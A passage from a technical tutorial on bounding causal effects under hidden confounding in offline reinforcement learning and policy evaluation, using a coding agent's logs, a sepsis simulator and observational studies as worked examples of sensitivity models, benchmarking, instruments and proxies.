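
π(Aₜ | Hₜ) / π(Aₜ | Hₜ, Uₜ).

Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that "off-policy" means only that the policy under study differs from the one that produced the data. The term doesn't imply the assumptions that connect the two policies.

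### Why the range widens with every step

The marginal sensitivity model limits each unknown factor. If the agent takes an action with probability p given the recorded history, the factor for that step must be between

α = p + (1 − p)/Λ and β = p + Λ(1 − p).

With p = 0.5 and Λ = 4, as in the coding log, these limits are α = 0.625 and β = 2.5. Over T such steps, the limits on the whole weight are αᵀ and βᵀ.

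Suppose the agent runs the tests half the time at each step, regardless of the recorded history, and half of the runs in which it always ran them passed. The true pass rate for always running the tests could be as low as 0.5αᵀ if the log contains too many runs that were going to pass, or as high as 1 − 0.5αᵀ if it contains too many that were going to fail.

| Steps | Λ = 1.1 | Λ = 2 | Λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
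| 1 | 48% to 52% | 38% to 63% | 31% to 69% |
| 5 | 40% to 60% | 12% to 88% | 5% to 95% |
| 10 | 31% to 69% | 3% to 97% | 0.5% to 99.5% |
| 20 | 20% to 80% | 0.2% to 99.8% | 0% to 100% |

Λ = 1.1 represents very weak confounding. Knowing the hidden variable would move the agent's probability of running the tests from 50 per cent to between 47.6 and 52.4 per cent. But over 20 steps, with this much confounding at each step, the pass rate could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

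Only a stronger assumption can narrow these ranges. If the log records nothing between the choices, a fixed property of the bug that influences every choice can produce either end of each range. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou likewise warn that limits set separately for each step may be too conservative to be useful.

*Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to treatments that change over time. It calculates how much hidden confounding at each stage would remove the estimated effect, which can show where a study is most vulnerable. But reassuring values at every stage don't guarantee that the overall result is robust, because confounding too weak to overturn the result at any one stage can overturn it if it occurs at all of them.

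### Policies that change only one decision

The analysis depends only on the steps where the new policy differs from the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a team makes the agent write a test first and then lets it act as usual. The agent's later choices depend on the same information as before, recorded or not, so their probabilities cancel between the numerator and the denominator, leaving only the factor for the first decision.

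The single-decision bounds therefore still apply, even if the bug's difficulty influences everything the agent does afterwards. For the coding log, the range of −0.50 to +0.25 at Λ = 4 holds no matter how many later choices each run contains. The multi-step problem arises only if the team also wants to control the later choices, or to replace the agent with one that lacks the same information.

A team can also make an action somewhat more or less likely instead of fixing it, and *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) studies such policies. If a new prompt made the coding agent write a test in a random fifth of the runs where it would otherwise have skipped one, the overall pass rate at Λ = 4 would change by between −5.8 and +1.8 percentage points. The small change limits the possible harm, but the range doesn't show whether tests help. The paper also characterises the sharp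 bounds for decisions at two or more times, but finds that practical estimators are still difficult to construct.

### Confounding at one known step

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden information influenced the agent's choice at only one step, and that the analyst knows which step. This is plausible when, for example, an expert makes the first decision by judgement and everyone then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. Ordinary weights are correct for the other steps, so the analyst needs to work out a worst case only for the step that hidden information influenced.

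Their limit on confounding is Rosenbaum's Γ. For the coding log, where Γ is 16, the lower bound on the pass rate with a test works like this:

1. Among runs with a test, half passed and half failed. The unknown quantity is how often the runs without a test would have passed with one.
2. The two groups contain the same kinds of run in different proportions. The *likelihood ratio* of a kind of run is its share of the group without a test divided by its share of the group with one.
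3. These ratios must average 1 over the runs with a test, and none can be more than Γ times another. In the worst case, the ratio is 32/17 for runs that failed and 2/17 for runs that passed.
4. The runs without a test would then have passed 0.5 × 2/17 = 1/17 of the time, or about 6 per cent.
5. Averaging this with the observed 50 per cent gives a pass rate for do(A = 1) of at least 28 per cent.

With many recorded variables, an analyst can't work out these ratios by hand. Namkoong and colleagues show that fitting a prediction κ with a *weighted squared loss* gives the bound instead. The loss is

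½(Y − κ)² if κ is too low, and ½Γ(Y − κ)² if κ is too high.

When Γ is 1, this loss is the ordinary squared loss, and the best κ is the average outcome, 0.5. When Γ is 16, the loss weights an overestimate 16 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best κ is lower. Solving 0.5 × (1 − κ) = 16 × 0.5 × κ gives κ = 1/17 again. Standard machine-learning software can minimise this loss with the recorded history as the input. For a run with later decisions, the analyst multiplies Y by the weights for those later steps before fitting.

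The method fits one model for each action available at the confounded step. If an agent has eight possible actions at each of five steps and the first step is confounded, the method fits eight models. Bounding every possible sequence of actions separately would require 8⁵ = 32,768 models.

Namkoong and colleagues compare their method with a naive bound that multiplies the weight of every good outcome by 1/Γ and the weight of every bad outcome by Γ. These weights needn't average 1, so the bound can be an impossible value. For example, if survival counts as +1 and death as −1, and the ordinary estimate has half the patients surviving, the naive lower bound with Γ = 5 is 0.5/5 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.4. The lowest possible average is −1, which would mean that every patient died.

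### The sepsis experiment

Namkoong and colleagues tested both bounds on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each of the simulator's 1,440 states combines a patient's diabetes status with four vital signs. At each of up to five steps, doctors can give or withhold antibiotics, mechanical ventilation, and drugs that raise blood pressure, for a total of eight possible actions.

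The policies compared differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and all acted optimally afterwards. In the simulated data, doctors were more likely to give antibiotics at the start to patients whose hidden variable favoured recovery. With a true Γ of 5, the probability was 69 per cent for these patients and 31 per cent for the others. Later decisions did not depend on the hidden variable.

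Giving antibiotics was better in the simulator, but the confounding exaggerated the benefit. The tipping point is the Γ at which the lower bound for giving antibiotics meets the upper bound for withholding them. It was 5.6 with the weighted loss and 1.75 with the naive bound. The true Γ was 5, so an analyst who allowed for that much confounding would have correctly concluded from the weighted loss that antibiotics were better, but could not have drawn a conclusion from the naive bound.

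Both tipping points apply only if confounding stops after the first decision, as it did by design in this simulation. If doctors had also used unrecorded information in later decisions, neither number would apply. In the table above, an analyst who allowed for one confounded step at Λ = 2 would report a range of 38 to 63 per cent, while allowing for ten would widen it to 3 to 97 per cent.

A second simulation compared two ways of helping children with autism to communicate, with hidden confounding in the second of two decisions. In one version, the ordinary estimate favoured the worse policy, but the bounds at the true Γ of 2 showed that confounding could explain its whole apparent advantage.

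The method is hard to extend to even a few confounded steps. With two to five, the calculation involves products of unknown likelihood ratios and the optimisation problem is no longer convex, so standard solvers may not find the true worst case. Namkoong and colleagues also found that beyond about ten steps, even without confounding, too few logged runs resemble the new policy to give reliable estimates.

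### Confounders that take a fresh value at each step

Some hidden variables, such as the load on a test server, can influence many decisions, but their values don't persist. If the load at one step is independent of the load at the next, the analyst can consider each step separately.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, assume that the hidden variable's value at each step is independent of its previous value and of the previous state and action. The hidden variable can then affect the future only through the next recorded state. This lets the analyst work backwards from the end of the run and find the worst case one step at a time.

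Let Qₜ(s, a) be the lowest possible value of taking action a in state s at step t, and Vₜ(s) the lowest possible value of following the new policy from s. The *robust Bellman equation* is

Qₜ(s, a) = minimum over w of E[w × (Rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(Sₜ₊₁)) | s, a]

Vₜ(s) = Σₐ π̄(a | s) Qₜ(s, a),

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The weights w must average 1 and stay between the limits α and β. An ordinary Bellman equation is the same but with every weight equal to 1.

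Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that the minimum has a simple form:

**α × (average over all logged next steps) + (1 − α) × (average over the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of them).**

The second term is a *tail average*, known in finance as expected shortfall. It accounts for the possibility that the log under-represents bad next steps because of what the agent knew. When Λ is 1, α is 1 and the tail average drops out. As Λ rises, the tail average gets more weight and covers a smaller, worse share of the outcomes.

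Suppose that the coding agent's build is either working or broken after each edit, and the run passes if the build works at the end. The agent runs the tests half of the time in either state. When it does, a working build still works at the next step 80 per cent of the time, and a broken one works at the next step 50 per cent of the time. With Λ = 2, α is 0.75 and the tail is the worst third of next steps. For a working build with one step left:

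1. The ordinary average is 0.80.
2. In the worst third, broken builds make up 20 of every 33.3 next steps, so the tail average is 13.3/33.3 = 0.40.
3. The lowest possible pass rate is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70.

For a broken build, all of the worst third is broken, so the lowest rate is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. With two steps left, the analyst uses 0.70 and 0.375 as the values of the next state, then repeats the calculation for each additional step. The table shows the results for a policy that always runs the tests, starting from a working build.

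| Steps | Ordinary estimate | Range with fresh values | Range from multiplying one-step limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% to 85% | 70% to 85% |
| 2 | 74% | 60% to 82% | 42% to 85% |
| 10 | 71% | 56% to 81% | 4% to 98% |

The range with fresh values levels off because the agent can repair a broken build, so the effect of a bad step fades. This doesn't always happen. For rewards that add up over a run, Kausik and colleagues prove only that the error of a robust lower bound has the same limit as that of fitted Q-evaluation, and this limit grows with the square of the number of steps. They also tighten the bound in some cases by requiring the environment to respond the same way at every step.

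The robust Bellman equation gives sharp bounds when there are two actions. With more than two, the bounds are still valid but can be too wide, because the equation finds a separate worst case for each action and there may be no single hidden variable that could produce them all.

Unlike a choice of Λ, the fresh-value assumption has a consequence the analyst can check. Given the current state and action, earlier states and actions should not help predict the next state. In the build example, a working build that was broken earlier in the run should be no more likely to break next than one that was never broken. If bugs differ in difficulty, the previously broken build probably will be more likely to break, because an earlier break suggests a hard bug.

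Kallus and Zhou make a related assumption in a method for long-run average reward. The method gives sharp bounds, but calculating them exactly is practical only when there are few states. Kallus and Zhou say that their assumption also allows a confounder that stays fixed for each individual, but their formal condition is then demanding, because switching to the new policy would have to change the time spent in each state by the same proportion for every value of the confounder. A policy that prevents broken builds mainly on hard bugs would violate this condition.

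*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not use Λ. It derives a lower bound on the value of the best policy from the limits of the reward alone. Like the single-decision bounds that put no limit on confounding, this method requires less judgement, but its bound is likely to be far below the true value.

### Confounders that last the whole run

Some hidden variables, such as task difficulty, a user's unstated preferences or a patient's chronic illness, stay the same throughout a run. In these cases, bounds that assume the hidden variable is redrawn at each step can exclude the true value. In the example from Kausik and colleagues where the logged actions ignore the hidden variable, Λ is 1, so these bounds shrink to a single, badly wrong number.

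If runs are long, the analyst may be able to sort them into groups, as described earlier, without assuming a limit on Λ. Kausik and colleagues used runs of 60 steps in their sepsis test and hid the patients' glucose readings from the sorting step, because these readings would have made diabetes too easy to detect. An analyst with a real log should instead use any recorded variable that reveals the confounder.

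For short runs, it can help to set an upper limit on the confounder's effect on the outcome. Suppose the log contains only a sequence of choices and a final result, and the analyst compares always running the tests with never running them. The bias is still γδ, where γ is the effect of a hard bug on the pass rate and δ is the difference in the share of hard bugs between the two groups. Since δ can't exceed 1 however long the runs are, the bias can't be larger than the effect of a hard bug. That effect is 50 points in the coding log, but if repeated runs showed it was only 10, the bias could be at most 10 points. Besides the formula's usual conditions, this limit assumes that difficulty is the only hidden confounder.

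In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) train several models, each with its own version of a hidden variable that is fixed for the run. All the models fit the log, but their predictions of what a new policy would achieve can differ. Pace and colleagues call the variance of these predictions *delphic uncertainty*. More data reduces ordinary uncertainty about a model's parameters, but not delphic uncertainty. Their algorithm subtracts a multiple of this variance from the estimated value of each action, so the learned policy avoids actions whose value depends heavily on the hidden variable.

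They tested the algorithm on records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, after removing variables such as age and diagnosis. The table compares the estimated scores of the learned policies with those of Conservative Q-Learning, a standard pessimistic method. Higher scores are better. Strength is the largest factor by which the probability of a treatment differs between two values of the hidden variables.

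| Hidden variables | Strength | Conservative Q-Learning | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The delphic method did better when the hidden variables strongly influenced treatment and about the same when they did not. Pace and colleagues calculated these scores using the variables they had removed, so the scores account for the confounding that the removal introduced. The scores don't account for anything the hospital never recorded, which Pace and colleagues acknowledge includes important information.

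The method also requires training many models, which takes a lot of computation. These models are only a sample of those that fit the log, so the penalty is not a guaranteed bound. A model outside the sample might predict a much worse result.

A further weakness is that the penalty can change a decision only if the models disagree more about one action than another. For the coding log, the model with hidden difficulty gives pass rates of 65 per cent with a test and 55 per cent without, while the model with no confounder gives 50 and 70 per cent. They disagree by 15 points about both actions, so both get the same penalty, and the algorithm would still choose direct editing. In the sepsis simulator, by contrast, delphic uncertainty was highest for the one treatment whose results were confounded by diabetes.

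### Which assumption fits which log

| What happened in the logged runs | Assumption to consider | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information may have influenced any choice, but the new policy changes only one | A limit on confounding at that decision | Changing later choices too, or using an agent with less information |
| A person or router used unrecorded information once, then recorded inputs determined every choice | Confounding at one known step | A hidden note, plan or message that influenced later choices |
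| Brief, unrelated disturbances affected both actions and results | Fresh values at each step | Disturbances that last for several steps |
| Tasks or users differed in unrecorded ways, and the runs are long | A fixed confounder that the analyst can recover | Groups that behave too much alike |
| Tasks or users differed in unrecorded ways, and the runs are short | A limit on the confounder's effect on the outcome | Other hidden confounders |

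The one-step assumption can hold if the hidden information influenced only one of the agent's choices, even if it affected the outcome for longer. Suppose a router saw the full task and chose a model, and the harness then followed fixed rules based on logged results. Only the router's choice was confounded, even though the task stayed hard throughout. A coding agent, however, keeps the files it read in its context window, so if the log omits them, every later choice may be confounded.

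Many logs fit more than one row. For example, a coding agent may face both hidden task difficulty and a server that is sometimes overloaded, and a method designed for one won't account for the other. In these cases, the safest approach is to evaluate a policy that changes a single decision, or to record more of what the agent saw.

Papers in this area also use Γ for different quantities. Kallus and Zhou use it for the limit called Λ here, as do Kausik and colleagues, while Pace and colleagues use it for a ratio of probabilities instead of odds. The coding log has a value of 4 under either of those definitions but 16 under Rosenbaum's. In a log with different numbers, all three values would differ.

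The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reporting a range when hidden confounding rules out a single estimate. Its example is a policy that improves survival by 2 to 8 per cent "under plausible confounding". For a sequence of decisions, the report should also state how long the confounding could last. In the build example, ten steps at Λ = 2 gave a range of 56 to 81 per cent assuming fresh values, and 4 to 98 per cent without that assumption.

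## Choosing how much hidden confounding to allow for

Whether a tipping point is reassuring depends on how the actions were chosen and what the analyst has already adjusted for. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) gives two examples where the size of the tipping point is misleading.

In 1976, Cameron and Pauling reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than 1,000 similar patients who didn't. Even allowing for sampling error, hidden differences between the groups would have had to add 100 days of survival to explain the gap. But the study didn't adjust for disease stage, and randomised trials later found no benefit.

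The second study compared people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash several years earlier with people who had not. The bereaved were 21 percentage points more likely to report persistent low mood, and a hidden difference of only 6 points would have removed the statistical evidence. Zhang and Small still find this result fairly convincing because the study included only drivers who were not responsible for the crash, and being in such a crash is close to random.

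The coding log is more like the vitamin C study, because the agent looked at each bug before deciding whether to write a test.

### Benchmarking against recorded variables

Analysts often use a recorded variable as a yardstick for the hidden ones. Jin and colleagues do this for Λ by leaving out each recorded variable in turn:

1. Estimate the probability of the action in each run from all the recorded variables.
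2. Leave one variable out and estimate the probabilities again.
3. Convert both probabilities to odds and divide the larger by the smaller. The largest ratio in any run is the Λ that this variable would have had if it had been hidden.
4. Repeat for the other variables and compare the results with the tipping point.

The table shows what the result for the coding log would have been if the log had also contained one of four invented variables. The last row gives the true value for difficulty.

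| Variable | How often the agent wrote a test | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the test server | 50% with faults, 50% without | 1 |
| Programming language | 55% in Python, 45% in others | 1.22 |
| Randomly assigned prompt | 65% with the prompt, 35% without | 1.86 |
| Reviewer's difficulty label | 68% if labelled hard, 32% if easy | 2.13 |
| Difficulty (hidden) | 80% if hard, 20% if easy | 4 |

The main objection to benchmarking is that the strongest causes may be the ones nobody logged. A harness can record the language automatically, but judging difficulty takes effort. Suppose a team had recorded only the language and assumed that nothing hidden was stronger. It would allow for a Λ of 1.22, well below the tipping point of 1.67, and wrongly conclude that writing a test does harm. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true strength of hidden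 confounding can differ from the benchmark by any amount, and no theorem connects the two.

Even a good measure of the confounder can be a poor benchmark for how much hidden confounding to allow for. The reviewer's label is right for 80 per cent of bugs and gives a benchmark of 2.13. Once the label is in the log, the allowance must cover what the true difficulty would add to it. For a bug labelled hard, the odds of a test are 2.13, but if the bug is really easy they are 0.25. Knowing the true difficulty would change the odds by a factor of 8.5, which is four times the benchmark.

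Benchmarks can also be too high. The prompt greatly changes the odds of a test, but leaving it out of the analysis causes no bias, because it affects the outcome only through the test. It therefore helps to measure each variable's relation to the outcome as well. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) gives formulas for a variable's relation to the outcome and to treatment, using the outcome variance the variable explains and the rise in the average odds of treatment when the variable is added back.

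*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) reports such measures for each recorded variable and finds that few of the variables are strongly related to both the treatment and the outcome. For one outcome, the strongest variable was total device usage, and its ρ, the correlation between its two kinds of prediction error, was only 0.10. Setting ρ to its maximum of 1 would have overstated the bias from leaving this variable out tenfold. These results are reassuring only about hidden variables that resemble the recorded ones.

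*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) describes two further problems. If a log contains labels from two reviewers, leaving out either one changes little because the other remains, so analysts should also leave out similar variables together. The second problem is that analysts can choose whichever yardstick makes their result look robust.

When the strength of a recorded confounder is used to judge how strong hidden confounding might be, that strength is itself an estimate. In data on 5,000 births, McClean and colleagues estimated that smoking by the mother lowers a baby's weight by 272 grams (95 per cent confidence interval 184 to 360). The strongest recorded confounder was the parents' education, and leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 grams. Hidden confounding would need to be 184/47 = 3.9 times as strong as the parents' education to bring the lower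 end of the confidence interval to zero. But the interval for the 47 grams ran from 0 to 118, and when they accounted for this uncertainty, the factor fell to about 3.

A reader of a published regression can make a simpler comparison, because a two-valued confounder can't cause more bias than its own effect on the outcome. Zhang and Small apply this to a study in which losing a sibling reduced women's education by 0.52 years. The study didn't record whether the sibling who died had been disabled. If the sibling's disability affected education no more than having a mother who gave birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years, it couldn't explain the whole reduction. The comparison is inconclusive once sampling error is included, because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

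### Asking the people who made or designed the decisions

People who know how the decisions were made can name confounders that no recorded variable resembles. An emergency physician told Namkoong and colleagues that unrecorded factors often affect both the first decision to give antibiotics for sepsis and the patient's outcome. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics. The physician's account shows that confounding is likely but not how strong it is. Namkoong and colleagues note that clinicians also rely on rules of thumb that are hard to quantify.

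Few people can guess an odds ratio directly, so it is better to ask for probabilities. A team could ask the coding agent's developers: "Among bugs that look the same in the log, how often would the agent write a test for the kind that most prompts it to, and for the kind that least does?" The overall odds are 1, so the answers convert easily:

| Developers' answer | Λ | Possible effect of a test |
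|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 1.5 | −0.33 to −0.04 |
| 30% to 70% | 2.33 | −0.43 to +0.14 |
| 20% to 80% (true) | 4 | −0.50 to +0.25 |

The first two answers differ by just 10 percentage points at each end, but only the first supports the conclusion that tests do harm. Developers can easily be wrong by this much, because they know what information the agent receives but not necessarily how strongly the agent responds to it. They may also want a particular answer.

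With a software agent, the team can check the guess by restarting the agent many times on each bug in a sample, from just before it starts to reason about the choice. In the coding example, the agent would write a test about 80 per cent of the time on some bugs and 20 per cent on others, which gives a Λ of 4 even if nobody knows how the bugs differ. This check misses rare kinds of bug and anything that varies between restarts, such as server load. With few restarts per bug, chance variation would make Λ look too large.

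### Using an experiment to find a minimum

If an experiment's results differ from the log's, the confounding must be at least strong enough to explain the difference. Suppose a large experiment on the same kinds of bug gives pass rates of 65 per cent with a test and 55 per cent without one.

1. In the log, half the runs had a test, and half of those passed. For the overall pass rate with a test to be 65 per cent, the other runs would have had to pass 80 per cent of the time with one.
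2. Those runs would then have failed 20 per cent of the time with a test, compared with 50 per cent for the runs that had one. Bugs that the agent fails to fix with a test must be 50/20 = 2.5 times as common in one group as in the other, so Λ is at least 2.5.
3. Similarly, the runs with a test would have failed 60 per cent of the time without one, compared with 30 per cent for the runs that had none. This requires a Λ of at least 2.
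4. Both must hold, so **Λ is at least 2.5**.

If the team knows only that the effect is +0.10, the minimum Λ is lower. For values of Λ in this range, the highest effect consistent with the log is 0.15Λ − 0.10 − 0.25/Λ, which reaches 0.10 at **Λ = 2.12**. The minimum is below 2.5 because other pass rates, such as 63 and 53 per cent, could also produce a 10-point effect.

The true value is 4, but no experiment of this kind could show that. Here is another explanation that fits both the log and the experiment:

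| Kind of bug | Number | Runs with a test | Odds of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed with or without a test | 5,500 | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Fixed only with a test | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |
| Never fixed | 3,500 | 2,500 | 2.5 |

Here Λ is exactly 2.5, because the hidden variable completely determines the outcome. Difficulty only partly predicts the outcome, so it would have to influence the agent's choice more strongly to produce the same bias. At the other extreme, a hidden variable unrelated to the outcome could have any Λ without causing a disagreement. De Bartolomeis and colleagues show that the experiment would then give a minimum Λ of 1.

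Sampling error lowers the minimum further. With only 200 randomised runs, the confidence interval for the effect starts at about −0.04, so the team could be confident only that Λ is at least about 1.5.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues reject the observational conclusion if this minimum is higher than the tipping point. They tested this rule on the Women's Health Initiative, in which an observational study suggested that hormone therapy protected against heart disease and stroke while a randomised trial suggested the opposite. Later work identified the time since a woman had started therapy as a strong confounder.

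| Outcome and women included | Tipping point | Minimum Λ from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no earlier therapy | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no earlier therapy | 1.017 | 1.052 |

The rule rejects both conclusions for all women. Among women with no earlier therapy, it rejects only the stroke conclusion, where experts suspect other confounders remain. But a minimum strength below the tipping point doesn't show that a conclusion is safe, because the true strength could be higher.

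The minimum also comes from an average, so biases that cancel out don't raise it. Confounding could be much stronger for tasks outside the experiment. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan et al., 2025) proves a more general limitation for estimates that vary with continuous recorded variables, such as file size. Even if the bias looks small in an experiment, it could be large within a range of file sizes too narrow for the experiment to detect it. An experiment therefore can't give a useful upper limit on confounding across all tasks without further assumptions.

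Fawkes and colleagues propose assuming that the bias changes smoothly between similar cases. In a simulation designed to satisfy that assumption, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect about 79 per cent of the time.

Jin and colleagues use a similar minimum to choose Λ for their job-training data, in which eligibility for training was randomised. They take the smallest Λ at which the sensitivity analysis gives a lower bound no higher than the one from the randomisation. This is a reasonable starting point, but an analyst should also try larger values.

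### Benchmarking at Booking.com

In October 2025, Bach and colleagues described how Booking.com combined benchmarking with expert judgement to study whether buying an extra product increases the number of accommodation bookings a customer makes over the next six months. The original analysis covered more than 20 million trips, but the published figures come from simulated data, so the true effect is known.

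The analysts first wrote a plan fixing the sample, treatment and outcome. They drew graphs of the likely causes and identified customer loyalty as the main concern, because the data captured it only partly. After adjusting for the recorded variables with machine learning, they estimated that the extra product led to 0.123 more bookings per buyer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.107 to 0.139). The robustness value was 5.4 per cent, or 4.8 per cent after allowing for sampling error.

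The analysts preferred to use the customer's membership variables, which are similar to loyalty, as the benchmark. A confounder as strong as these would explain 11 per cent of the remaining variation in bookings but only 0.3 per cent on the treatment side. The first figure is above the robustness value and the second is far below it, so the analysts had to calculate the bias from both. With a confounder of this strength, the lowest possible effect was 0.084, or 0.071 after allowing for sampling error.

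The company's team also tried a confounder as strong as all the loyalty measures combined. This made the lower bound negative, but the data scientists and business experts judged it implausibly strong. They concluded that the effect was positive and fairly robust.

In the simulated data, the analysts were right about the direction of the effect, but the preferred benchmark allowed for slightly too little confounding. The true effect was 0.070, just below even the lower limit that allowed for sampling error, although the analysts had set ρ to 1, the most cautious value. Bach and colleagues say that they usually then reduce ρ to a benchmarked value, which here would have moved the lower bound further from the truth.

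### What a report should contain

1. **Estimate:** the effect and its confidence interval.
2. **Assumption:** what must be true for the estimate to be causal, and which likely confounders the log omits.
3. **Tipping point:** the strength at which the conclusion fails, the scale used, and the value after allowing for sampling error.
4. **Yardstick:** the strength that the analyst considers plausible, and the evidence for it.
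5. **Verdict:** whether the conclusion survives at that strength, and the range of possible effects.

For the coding log, a team that had restarted its agent on a sample of bugs but had not run an experiment could write:

Runs in which the agent began by writing a test passed 20 percentage points less often than runs in which it did not (95 per cent confidence interval 18 to 22). This difference is the effect of writing a test only if nothing missing from the log influenced both the agent's choice and the result. The log omits the files that the agent read before choosing, which may show how hard the bug was. A hidden factor that changed the odds of writing a test by a factor of 1.67 could explain the whole difference, and a factor of 1.59 would be enough after allowing for sampling error. When we restarted the agent on a sample of bugs, it wrote a test about 80 per cent of the time on some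 and 20 per cent on others, which corresponds to a factor of 4. With confounding that strong, the effect could be anywhere from −50 to +25 points, so we cannot tell from the log whether writing a test helps or harms.

### Does sensitivity analysis give false reassurance?

Critics say that researchers use sensitivity analysis mainly to reassure readers, and examples are easy to find. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a clinical paper about a complication of pregnancy, reports an E-value of 1.73 and calls its result "moderately robust". The apparent effect in the coding log has a higher E-value, 2.15, even though it is in the wrong direction.

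The choice of model can also make a result look stronger. Most methods assume the worst possible match between the hidden confounder and the outcomes. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) shows that relaxing this assumption even slightly can substantially increase the reported robustness. The relaxed assumption may well be more realistic, but an analyst who tries both models and reports only the more favourable result will mislead readers.

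VanderWeele and Mathur reply that almost any quantitative tool can be misused, and that better reporting is the remedy. Omitting the sensitivity analysis would give even more false reassurance, because it usually means assuming there is no hidden confounding. But researchers who report a tipping point without a benchmark for how much confounding is plausible can still call almost any number robust.

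Agreeing on the important confounders before looking at the results can make this harder. *Associations of cannabis use, tobacco use, and incident anxiety*, a review of observational studies, uses a "confounder matrix", in which experts first agree on what a study should adjust for and reviewers then record what each study adjusted for. A team analysing agent logs could similarly write down its benchmark before calculating the tipping point, and report any stronger benchmark it rejected, as Bach and colleagues did.

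## Acting when the estimated effect does not survive

Plausible confounding could reverse the estimate from the coding log, but the team still has to decide what its agent should do. The team can look for data that identify the effect in another way, choose a policy that limits the possible loss, run an experiment, or leave the agent unchanged while collecting a better log.

### Instruments

An instrumental variable can identify an effect without any record of the confounder. Shao and colleagues list three conditions for an instrument:

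- it is independent of the hidden confounder;
- it changes how likely the action is;
- it affects the outcome only through the action.

The randomly assigned prompt that recommends tests meets all three. Adjusting for this prompt made the bias worse, but using it as an instrument gives the right answer:

1. With the prompt, 65 per cent of runs had a test and 61.5 per cent passed.
2. Without it, 35 per cent had a test and 58.5 per cent passed.
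3. A coin flip assigned the prompt, so both groups had the same mix of bugs. Only the extra tests can explain the extra passes.
4. An increase of 30 points in tests raised the pass rate by 3 points, so the effect of a test is 3/30 = **+0.10**.

This is the *ratio estimator*. With Z for the instrument, it is

effect = [E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(A | Z = 1) − E(A | Z = 0)].

When the action or instrument has more values, the analyst looks for a function f whose errors average zero at every value of the instrument, that is, E[Y − f(A) | Z] = 0.

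Some logs contain instruments by accident. If a service randomly limits access to the test runner, agents will write fewer tests in the affected runs. But the limit may also stop an agent from checking its final fix, which would lower the pass rate directly. Suppose that writing a test raises the pass rate by 10 points, and that the limit reduces the share of runs with a test by 30 points and directly lowers the pass rate by 1 point. The pass rate would fall by 4 points in total, so the estimated effect of writing a test would be 4/30, or +13 points. If the limit reduced the share of runs with a test by only 3 points, the same direct effect would make the estimate 1.3/3, or +43 points. With a weak instrument, the third condition must therefore hold almost exactly, and the analyst can't establish from the log that it does. The analyst has replaced ignorability with another untestable assumption,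 although it may be easier to defend.

Instruments also require a lot of data. With 10,000 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate using the prompt as an instrument is about +0.03 to +0.17. An experiment that assigned the action itself would need only about 850 runs for the same precision.

The ratio applies only to runs in which the instrument changed the agent's action, provided that the prompt never made the agent skip a test it would otherwise have written. Jin and colleagues point out that nobody can identify such runs in advance in new data, and that a different instrument would change the action in different runs. If tests helped on hard bugs and did equal harm on easy ones, so that their average effect was zero, a prompt that changed the agent's choice only on hard bugs would still make tests look helpful.

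An instrument can help even when it doesn't fully identify the effect. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) shows that stronger instruments can narrow the bounds on the effect, which brings the best policy an analyst can find closer to the best possible one.

### Proxies

Another approach uses two noisy proxies for the hidden confounder. Suppose the coding log contained the reviewer's difficulty label, W, which is right for 80 per cent of bugs, and the older agent's result on the same bug, Z. Adjusting for the label alone gave an estimate of −0.12, whereas using both proxies gives the correct effect.

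| Runs | Labelled hard | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Test, older agent passed | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| Test, older agent failed | 73.3% | 45.6% |
| No test, older agent passed | 24.6% | 76.2% |
| No test, older agent failed | 40.0% | 63.3% |

1. Among runs with a test, the pass rate falls by 0.83 points for each extra point in the share labelled hard. The slope is the same among runs without one.
2. Reviewers labelled half of all bugs hard, so the analyst reads each line at 50 per cent.
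3. For runs with a test, this gives 61.4 + 0.83 × 4.3 = 65 per cent.
4. For runs without one, it gives 76.2 − 0.83 × 25.4 = 55 per cent.

The difference is the true effect, +10 points. The analyst didn't need to know how accurate the labels were, because comparing the bugs the older agent fixed with those it didn't shows how the label and the pass rate change together as bugs get harder.

In general, the analyst looks for a *bridge function* h that satisfies

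E[Y − h(W, A) | Z, A] = 0,

and then averages h(W, a) over all runs to get the pass rate for do(a). Liao and colleagues use equations of this form. They also combine logs from different settings, so that one log can supply the response to an action and another the distribution of a proxy.

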